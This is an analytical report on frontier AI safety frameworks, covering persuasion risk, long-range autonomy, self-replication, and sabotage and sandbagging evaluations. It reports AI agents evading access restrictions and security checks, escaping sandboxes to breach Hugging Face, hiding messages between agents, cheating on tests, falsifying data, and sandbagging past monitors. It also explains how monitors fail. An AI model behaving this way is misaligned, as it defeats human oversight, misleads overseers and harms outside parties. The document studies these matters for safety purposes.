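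Even by the older standard, the experiments leave the severity of the risk uncertain. If a campaign got one voter in twenty into a conversation in the week before a vote, and each conversation moved the voter's agreement by ten points, average agreement across the electorate would move by half a point. Points on an agreement scale don't translate directly into votes, but an effect of that size could matter in a very close race and would be too small to matter in most others.

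Persuasion fits least well with OpenAI's requirement that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable." Opinions shift slowly, opponents can answer back, and most of the measured effect fades within months. Even an enormous harm could fail this requirement if it were slow and spread out. If persuasive sales bots cost 300 million people $1,000 each over several years, the $300 billion total would meet OpenAI's bar for severity, but the losses would build up gradually, and regulators, banks and courts could step in along the way.

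The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought this was the only criterion that could technically explain the exclusion. He accepts its purpose, since a problem that people can fix after it starts is less urgent, and he would leave Medium-level persuasion to other teams and to society. But he objects that persuasion may remove the will to fix it, because people who have changed their minds don't usually want to change them back. A model at the Critical level, able to persuade almost anyone, could also convince its testers that it was below that level.

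His argument is strongest for a level of persuasive ability that no experiment has shown. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who began by opposing the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. That is a large effect, but about half of the opponents still did not support the position. A simpler objection applies to existing models, because some decisions are made on a fixed date. A campaign just before a referendum only needs to change opinions until the polls close, and voters who change back a month later can't take back their votes.

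The decision therefore rests on two of the five criteria, severity as OpenAI defines it and the requirement that harm be immediate or irreparable. Better experiments could settle how measurable persuasion is, but not whether damage to an election should count as severe harm. That is a question of values, which OpenAI answered through its definition of severity.

### Google DeepMind's opposite choice

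In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. It gave the risk a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. In November 2025 the company reported that its model Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level.

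Google DeepMind's definition avoids some of the difficulties OpenAI raised. It covers only manipulation in high-stakes situations, which leaves out most ordinary argument and so answers part of the anonymous researcher's complaint about ambivalence. The harm must still be severe, but it does not have to be immediate or irremediable. The definition also refers to change over the course of interactions with the model, which is close to what the large experiments measure.

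"Substantially" in the level's definition could mean five points on an agreement scale or fifty, so the published experiments can't show how close today's models are to the level. A finding that a model is below it depends heavily on where the company draws the line. Even so, Google DeepMind discloses in its report that it looked for the danger and what it concluded, information that OpenAI's framework no longer requires OpenAI to provide.

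### Monitoring after release

OpenAI relies instead on rules for users and on catching people who break them. The rules can't depend on the model refusing to argue, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, two of the models in the 2026 experiments, both argued for the political positions researchers assigned to them. A single conversation can look the same whether it is a policy debate with a paid volunteer or part of an election campaign, so OpenAI has to work out who is using the model and for what purpose.

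The society-wide measures OpenAI supports have a different weakness. Provenance standards help people tell whether a video is authentic or an AI wrote a text. But labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive, according to evidence cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. Provenance standards therefore help more against forgery than against a good argument or a series of fluent false claims.

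Investigations can expose influence campaigns that use ChatGPT. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. They also ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, and its local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

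No test before release could have found the research centre or the invented journalists. Investigators also learned about the material's reach, which experiments with paid volunteers can't measure. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention.

The investigation could not measure persuasion itself. An official denial is a sign that a claim had spread, but it isn't evidence of how many people believed it, and a count of articles measures only output. To find out whether readers changed their minds, OpenAI would have needed to survey them before and after they read the material, along with a similar group who had not seen it. The number of campaigns caught also can't be used to work out how many went unnoticed. And OpenAI could ban the accounts only after some of the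 material was already circulating.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to produce documents, articles and comments, according to the report. In the experiments, effects were largest in long one-to-one conversations, so the limited response to the Iranian comments is weak evidence that such conversations would fail. A campaign built on private chats would also leave less public material for outsiders to find. OpenAI could search its own records if the chats ran on its models, but operators could use other models. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model with freely downloadable weights and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This made the small model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Testing OpenAI's models before release would not stop anyone from doing the same, which supports the company's view that the problem is partly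 one for society. But OpenAI's monitoring would not detect such a campaign either, because the campaign would not involve an OpenAI account.

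## Long-range autonomy and self-replication: moved to research status

In April 2025, OpenAI downgraded two parts of its old model autonomy category to Research Categories: the ability to act alone over long periods and the ability to self-replicate. It said it did not yet understand these threats well enough to track them, whereas it had dropped persuasion because it did not think the risk belonged in its framework. By the end of July 2026, a watchdog had accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that, on OpenAI's reading, depended on long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's models had spent days breaking into another company's systems with no human directing them.

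### How OpenAI divided model autonomy

Version 2 split model autonomy into three parts. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category because it saw a sudden, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI research as a distinct risk that was plausible, net new and possibly irremediable. It also said that the tests for self-improvement differ from those for the other two parts.

OpenAI defines Long-range Autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions that is enough to cause one of the harms described in a High threshold, such as a cyberattack.

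Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain the resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether someone told the model to do this or it acted on its own initiative. A model that copied itself to a rented server and paid for it with freelance work would not meet the definition until its crimes had caused severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

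The definition also says the model must do all this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Read literally, this would exclude a model that hacked its way onto new servers, one of the more obvious ways to replicate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) first read the clause that way, but writes that he has since received assurances that OpenAI did not intend that meaning.

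OpenAI said it made the change because the threat models for these two risks were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive. It said both could qualify later.

Mowshowitz agreed that the three risks were distinct but rejected the claim that two of them were immature. He thought models were close to replicating autonomously, citing a report published that week on RepliBench, UK AISI's tests for the skills a model would need to replicate. He also objected to defending only against moves that someone can lay out in detail, because a sufficiently capable model may find a route its developers did not foresee.

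He proposed thresholds that OpenAI could use without a precise test. A model would be Critical if it could survive and replicate profitably in the wild with minimal instruction, and High if it could do so after a person had listed the approaches to try. OpenAI would judge this qualitatively and treat a model as High if it suspected that it might be.

Later results from UK AISI support part of his case. Success on simplified replication tests, which include obtaining computing power and passing identity checks, rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. But UK AISI considered real-world replication unlikely at that point, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* noted that the skills were improving "only in controlled, simplified environments".

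The difference matters because replication requires many steps in a row. If a model had one try at each of five independent steps and a 60% chance of success at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. Real companies also look for fraud and close suspicious accounts. The RepliBench results are good evidence that the ability was growing fast, but weaker evidence that it was close to complete.

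### How the cybersecurity rules refer to autonomy

The lack of a measure for long-range autonomy matters in practice because OpenAI's cybersecurity rules refer to it. OpenAI lists two risks for a model that is High in cybersecurity. One is that attackers could carry out more attacks with less effort. The other arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model that could get around monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what it can affect) might leave OpenAI unable to track or control any other risk.

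Another column of the same table lists the safeguards OpenAI requires at this level. For "large-scale internal deployment", these include protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. The entry does not mention autonomy.

The table can therefore be read in two ways. If the words "in conjunction with" also limit the safeguards, OpenAI can omit the safeguards for any model that lacks long-range autonomy, and it needs some way to identify those models. If the words describe only the risk, any model rated High in cybersecurity requires the safeguards.

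### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

This question became urgent in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards for internal use. The card adds that OpenAI had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions.

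The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. If true, this could have violated SB 53, a California law that had required large AI developers since January to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Nolan (2026) reported both sides for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

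OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

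Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the rule was unclear, writing after he read the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Fines for violating SB 53 can run into millions of dollars. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The entry on safeguards contains no condition, which favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's reading fits better with a separate provision in the framework, which calls for a safeguards report when a model combines Long-range Autonomy with a High rating in any Tracked Category. That provision would be redundant for cybersecurity if a High rating there already triggered the same protection.

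Another part of the framework weakens OpenAI's position. Version 2 lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. This suggests that a report from OpenAI arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous could have satisfied both sides.

The two sides disagreed less about what safeguards were in place. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time, and acknowledged in the card that this monitoring would be inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It also acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

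The card's cybersecurity results are mixed evidence of autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex broke through 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through these attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it failed two of the scenarios that involved evading defences or hijacking network infrastructure. It also solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that requires planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

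OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it could not rule this out. But for long-range autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards. The Midas Project was in effect asking OpenAI to apply the more cautious approach it used for cybersecurity to autonomy as well.

### What outside evaluators measured

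METR has the best-known measure of autonomous ability, the 50% time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%.

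METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long a model can work alone, and that models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

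| Model and date of METR's report | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | Not listed here |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out attempts with cheating | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | Over 270 h | None given |

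In its November 2025 report, METR used these numbers to judge the risk of what it calls rogue replication. A model capable of this could get and keep the resources it needs to run independently of people, and evade attempts to shut it down. METR treats this ability as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover. It therefore had a threat model for self-replication only seven months after OpenAI called its own immature.

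METR projected the past growth in the horizon of OpenAI's models and took a value near the top of the range, which gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It then assumed that real-world performance would fall short, because agents that could solve hard coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Finally, it compared the result with what replication would require, including reliable work under pressure from police and fraud investigators. METR concluded that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to become capable of rogue replication over the following six months if the trend held.

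This evidence is indirect because METR inferred the limits of replication mainly from software tasks and did not have the model try to survive on its own. METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, such as the claim that OpenAI had shared every technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend.

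By the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could no longer get a clear result from its measure. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In May it added a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Sol also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard set-up, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow.

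METR (2026) considered none of its three estimates for Sol robust. The lowest is in line with the worst case projected for April, although that projection used the older set of tasks. The other two are far above it. METR relied mainly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. It gave no new verdict on rogue replication, although the six months covered by its last one had passed.

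Two practical problems also limit how far readers can rely on METR in place of OpenAI's own tests. METR doesn't test every model and can be slow to publish. Its estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex came out 15 days after the system card, when the dispute had already begun, and in May 2026 it still had no estimate for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post on Sol because the post contained confidential information. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

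### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Sol's cheating affected only test scores. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes similar persistence in a model that staff were using for real work. OpenAI had built this model to work alone for very long periods, and it had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of employees and monitored its use.

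Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, while working on a public contest, it found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest instructions were to post them on a public site. The model followed the contest instructions and spent an hour getting past a restriction on outside access to do so.

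The result was harmless, but OpenAI could not fully undo it. Although the company quickly took down the submission, several contestants had already seen the method, and at least six later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other AI systems had submitted for the same problem, and deliberately evaded a security check that had blocked its first attempt.

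OpenAI wrote that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. It paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. Its models had been losing track of their instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that covers the whole course of the work. Checking one action at a time can miss a problem when every step looks acceptable but the combined result does not.

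To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay is weaker evidence of how they would handle new ones.

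OpenAI said the episode supported gradual release, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. Limited access contained the damage. But OpenAI had acknowledged in February that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, and it later gave employees a model designed to have more of it. The account doesn't make clear whether better tests were unavailable or OpenAI had not yet put enough work into them.

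### The Hugging Face incident

The day after OpenAI published this account, it disclosed a much more serious incident. During cybersecurity evaluations that month, its models had escaped their isolated test environments, reached the internet, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later said the main model involved was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

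According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mostly trying to cheat on an evaluation called ExploitGym. It contains 898 hacking tasks, and OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Agents that should have been working separately found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. Unable to solve the tasks, they searched other companies' systems for the answers.

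Many agents continued for days after they had an answer, because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it. Some saw the messages, recognised the activity as wrong and refused to take part. The others gained extensive access to Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

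Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to its own models four days later. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, but its security leaders did not understand that the agents had been communicating.

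OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it had considered the riskiest work, but did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident. OpenAI later tested its current monitoring system on the records and found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

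The evaluations also lacked many of the protections that OpenAI applies to its public products. This was partly deliberate, since the purpose was to find out what the models could do. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

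OpenAI's account has had some independent scrutiny from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the models' conduct for METR and reported their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. That is a short time to study an incident that involved many agents over several weeks, and they described their work as an attempt to form an independent understanding.

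The incident revived the February dispute. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who recalled OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. He said the model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. Calvin thought the model also appeared to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and said it was still reviewing the incident.

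Johnston's description fits OpenAI's definition well, since the agents carried out a real cyberattack over several days without human direction. But they pooled their work, so the attack shows what a large group of agents could do, but not how far one could have got alone. It also doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. The agents gained access to outside computers, which is one part of self-replication, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe any model copying its own weights and running elsewhere.

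### What tracked status could have changed

The long-running model is the clearer case of a gap in testing. It was unusually autonomous, and OpenAI's tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. If Long-range Autonomy had been a Tracked Category, OpenAI would have needed a threshold and a test for it. Version 2 applies to some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier, so it might have covered this model.

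A capability test might still have missed the problem. OpenAI already knew the model could work for a long time, because it had trained the model to do so. It had not foreseen how often the model would use that persistence to get around restrictions. To find that out before giving employees access, OpenAI would have had to give the model long, realistic tasks with obstacles and watch how it behaved. A threshold could have helped, though, by requiring OpenAI to monitor the whole course of the model's work from the first day of internal use.

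The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence for tracking autonomy, because it happened in a domain that OpenAI already tracked. OpenAI was testing hacking ability as its framework required, and the testing created the danger because thorough elicitation means giving a capable model good tools and few restrictions. Without better isolation and monitoring, similar tests for self-replication could have caused another incident.

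Tracked status might have helped indirectly, through the rule that OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about. If OpenAI had measured long-range autonomy and found it in a model rated High in cybersecurity, the rule would have required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, even as OpenAI read it. Those safeguards could have included the monitoring that would have raised the alarm a day earlier. But OpenAI might not have counted an evaluation as a deployment, and its staff had already failed to act on several other warnings.

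OpenAI can also cite METR's results in support of its original decision. METR is a leading evaluator, and its estimates for one model range from 11 hours to more than 270, so it is hard to argue that long-range autonomy clearly meets the "measurable" criterion. Self-replication has the same problem because the available tests cover separate skills in simplified settings.

But OpenAI could be cautious without a precise measure by presuming that a model has long-range autonomy until tests rule it out, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability. This would have settled the February dispute without any new test. It would also have required more computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. By September OpenAI was accepting this kind of overhead for its most capable model. When it released Astra, OpenAI said it had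 strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, whether from misuse or misalignment. The wording that caused the dispute was still in force in early December.

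## Sabotage and the undermining of safeguards

In AI safety, sabotage means a model covertly damaging the work, tests or safeguards of the people who run it. For example, a model might plant a weakness in a monitoring system's code, or do a safety experiment badly and report that it went well. In sandbagging, a related behaviour, a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI places both in its Research Categories, but has tested for them more than for self-replication or nuclear weapons. In September 2026 it reported that, when told to, GPT-6 Astra could fail tests on purpose without its monitors noticing.

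### Ability and propensity

Testers measure a model's ability to sabotage by instructing it to sabotage something and seeing whether it succeeds unnoticed. To measure its propensity to sabotage without being told to, they give it an ordinary task in which sabotage is possible or tempting, and watch what it does.

A finding of low propensity is reassuring only if the testers would have noticed misconduct. If a model can hide what it does, or can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, a clean result doesn't show whether the model is well-behaved or deceptive. How informative a propensity test is therefore depends on the results of the ability tests.

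Sandbagging creates the same problem in every other domain, because a low score in biology or hacking may not reflect what the model can do. It is harder to correct for than refusals, which testers can see. Astra scored 63.3% on a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, below the warning line of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. Testers can't make the same correction for sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake.

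Even moderate sandbagging could change a test result. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 38.6% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting with a warning threshold of 36.4%, so a much smaller drop would have put it below the threshold. There is no sign that Luna underperformed deliberately.

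### OpenAI's conditional responses

OpenAI defines sandbagging as the ability and propensity to respond to a test in a way that "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions". This is broader than deliberate failure, because it would also include a model that behaves better when it notices a test. For a model at any level of capability, the potential response is to find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging, or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

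Undermining Safeguards covers a model's deception, its collusion with the models that oversee it, and slower sabotage such as building vulnerabilities into safeguard code. The potential response applies only if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. OpenAI's case for its safeguards must then hold up against whatever ability or propensity the testers discovered.

If testers found that a model below High in all three Tracked Categories plants flaws in monitoring code, there would be no safeguards case to strengthen, because OpenAI requires safeguards against severe harm only from High upwards. The Safety Advisory Group could recommend no further action. This is somewhat logical, because a model too weak to cause severe harm would still be too weak after defeating its safeguards.

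The reasoning has two weaknesses. A model may be rated below High because it sandbagged, in which case the condition misses exactly the kind of model it should catch. A weak model can also do lasting damage if developers use it to write safeguards or run safety research for a stronger one, because any flaws it plants would still be there when the stronger model is in use. The gap is currently small for OpenAI's main products, since the company treats all the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models as High in at least two categories. It matters more for smaller models that work in the background.

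For models above the threshold, the response still depends on someone discovering that safeguards have been undermined. Stein-Perlman worried in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that models would undermine safeguards and that this might be hard to notice.

### Outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a research agent, would deliberately do AI safety research badly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage when Sol was left to itself. UK AISI also placed Sol in tasks where sabotage had already begun. Sol actively continued it in about 1% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those runs, Sol reasoned about the sabotage privately but did not mention it to the user.

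UK AISI took this as initial evidence against a strong tendency to sabotage safety research, but advised caution because it had covered few scenarios. Sol showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of the unprompted runs and 9% of the others. In separate hacking tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples. During one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at UK AISI.

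UK AISI also tested how well monitors could detect misconduct by Sol. A monitor is usually another AI model that reads a record of what the first model did. Some monitors see only the model's actions and messages, while others also see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When Sol carried out an unwanted task under cover of a legitimate one, monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable than those that also read its reasoning. In another test, Sol was told to aim for impossibly good scores. Its reasoning often described its own methods as cheating, but it then played them down to the user. Sol's reports would have misled people who relied on them, though its reasoning usually revealed the cheating.

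Apollo Research's results on sandbagging were also mixed. In one test, Sol kept its accuracy despite an incentive to answer wrongly. In another, it was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that Sol might be less aware of tests, or might only be less likely to reveal that awareness.

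Evidence published after the release was less favorable to Sol. In September, OpenAI reported a newer Apollo test, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, in which Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that many copies of Sol had written themselves instructions during training to hide mistakes from the user, including instructions to invent missing historical data without disclosing it. UK AISI's finding may still be right, because it concerned different tasks. But Sol did no unprompted sabotage in one simulated research job and falsified data in more than a third of runs in another, so a low rate in a few scenarios is weak evidence of how a model will behave in others.

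### GPT-6 Astra: better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to misbehave without being told to, but better at hiding misconduct when instructed to.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits server when its assigned hacking task was very hard or impossible | Propensity | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | Propensity | 64% | 19% |
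| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | Propensity | 73 | 34 |
| Obeyed instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning (for reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens) | Ability | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor reading its reasoning, after instructions to evade it | Ability | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The improvement in propensity is probably real. OpenAI built the test with warnings after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have practised on it. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI removed the cases in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI could not remove cases in which a model noticed the test but wrote nothing about it.

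UK AISI's results were less favourable. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, including open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, UK AISI found Astra more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out such attacks. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and UK AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. It found no sabotage of AI safety research by Astra.

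In Apollo's welfare task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a tiny fraction of Sol's rate. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would do. However, at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in about half of Apollo's samples.

The sandbagging results are the most worrying because deliberate failures went mostly undetected even when a monitor had access to more than the model's reasoning. OpenAI used 400 multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge and a set of programming tasks. When Astra was instructed to evade detection, the reasoning monitor missed all of its deliberate failures on the programming tasks. OpenAI also ran the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which covers the model's actions as well. That layer caught 2.1% of the deliberate programming failures and almost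 none of the deliberate wrong answers to the questions. It did no better on those questions with Sol, so this weakness did not begin with Astra. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Monitors did much better against active sabotage. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage copies of the company's internal services, a specialised monitor with the full record missed almost nothing, although the system in everyday use sometimes didn't rate the problem as urgent enough to page the security team. Sabotage usually involves an action that a monitor can see, whereas a model that sandbags only has to do less than it could.

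OpenAI also gave Astra difficult maths problems to solve secretly during programming work, and a monitor that could see the full record caught it every time. This suggests that Astra cannot yet hide the long reasoning that complicated misconduct would need. But it needs to write down less of its reasoning than earlier models did. UK AISI tested how well models solve competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning. Sol had a 50% chance of solving problems that take people 3.6 minutes, while Astra had the same chance with problems that take 30.9 minutes, though UK AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. UK AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors.

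These results are mostly about ability. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor caught its sandbagging about as often as before. But in another experiment, in which OpenAI told Astra to attack an off-limits server, merely mentioning the monitor made the attack harder to detect from Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) treats the findings as a reason to develop audits that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

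Detection also has to lead to action. Mint reported that on 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

### Anthropic's risk reports and Google's tests

In October 2025, Anthropic tried to bring evidence of this kind together in a single argument when it published a pilot sabotage risk report on the models it had deployed that summer, mainly Claude Opus 4. It examined whether a model's own misaligned actions could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered the model's goals, its ability to act undetected, and the monitoring and security around it, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February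 2026.

Anthropic published the pilot with an internal review and an outside review by METR, which agreed with the overall level of risk but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. METR assessed the whole argument as well as contributing results, so readers get an outside assessment that OpenAI's summaries of outside tests don't provide. But Anthropic removed some sensitive passages from the public version, and readers can't reproduce the "very low" judgement from a score. The reports concern a model acting on its own, so they leave out misuse by people.

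*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in situations Google had designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is evidence about Argon's propensity for sabotage, but it doesn't show whether Argon could have sabotaged the monitoring unnoticed if Google had told it to, which OpenAI measured with Astra.

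In the same account, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often but took undisclosed shortcuts more often. A company that looked only at how often the model discussed shortcuts would have thought it was becoming more honest. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's greater control over its reasoning does not come from significant direct pressure of this kind, and it is still looking for the cause.

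### Whether a result can stop a release

By the end of 2026, sabotage and sandbagging were no longer untested at OpenAI. Outside evaluators had examined both of its latest flagship models, and OpenAI had published unfavorable results about its own monitors. But as in the other Research Categories, OpenAI is not automatically required to hold back a model because of any score.

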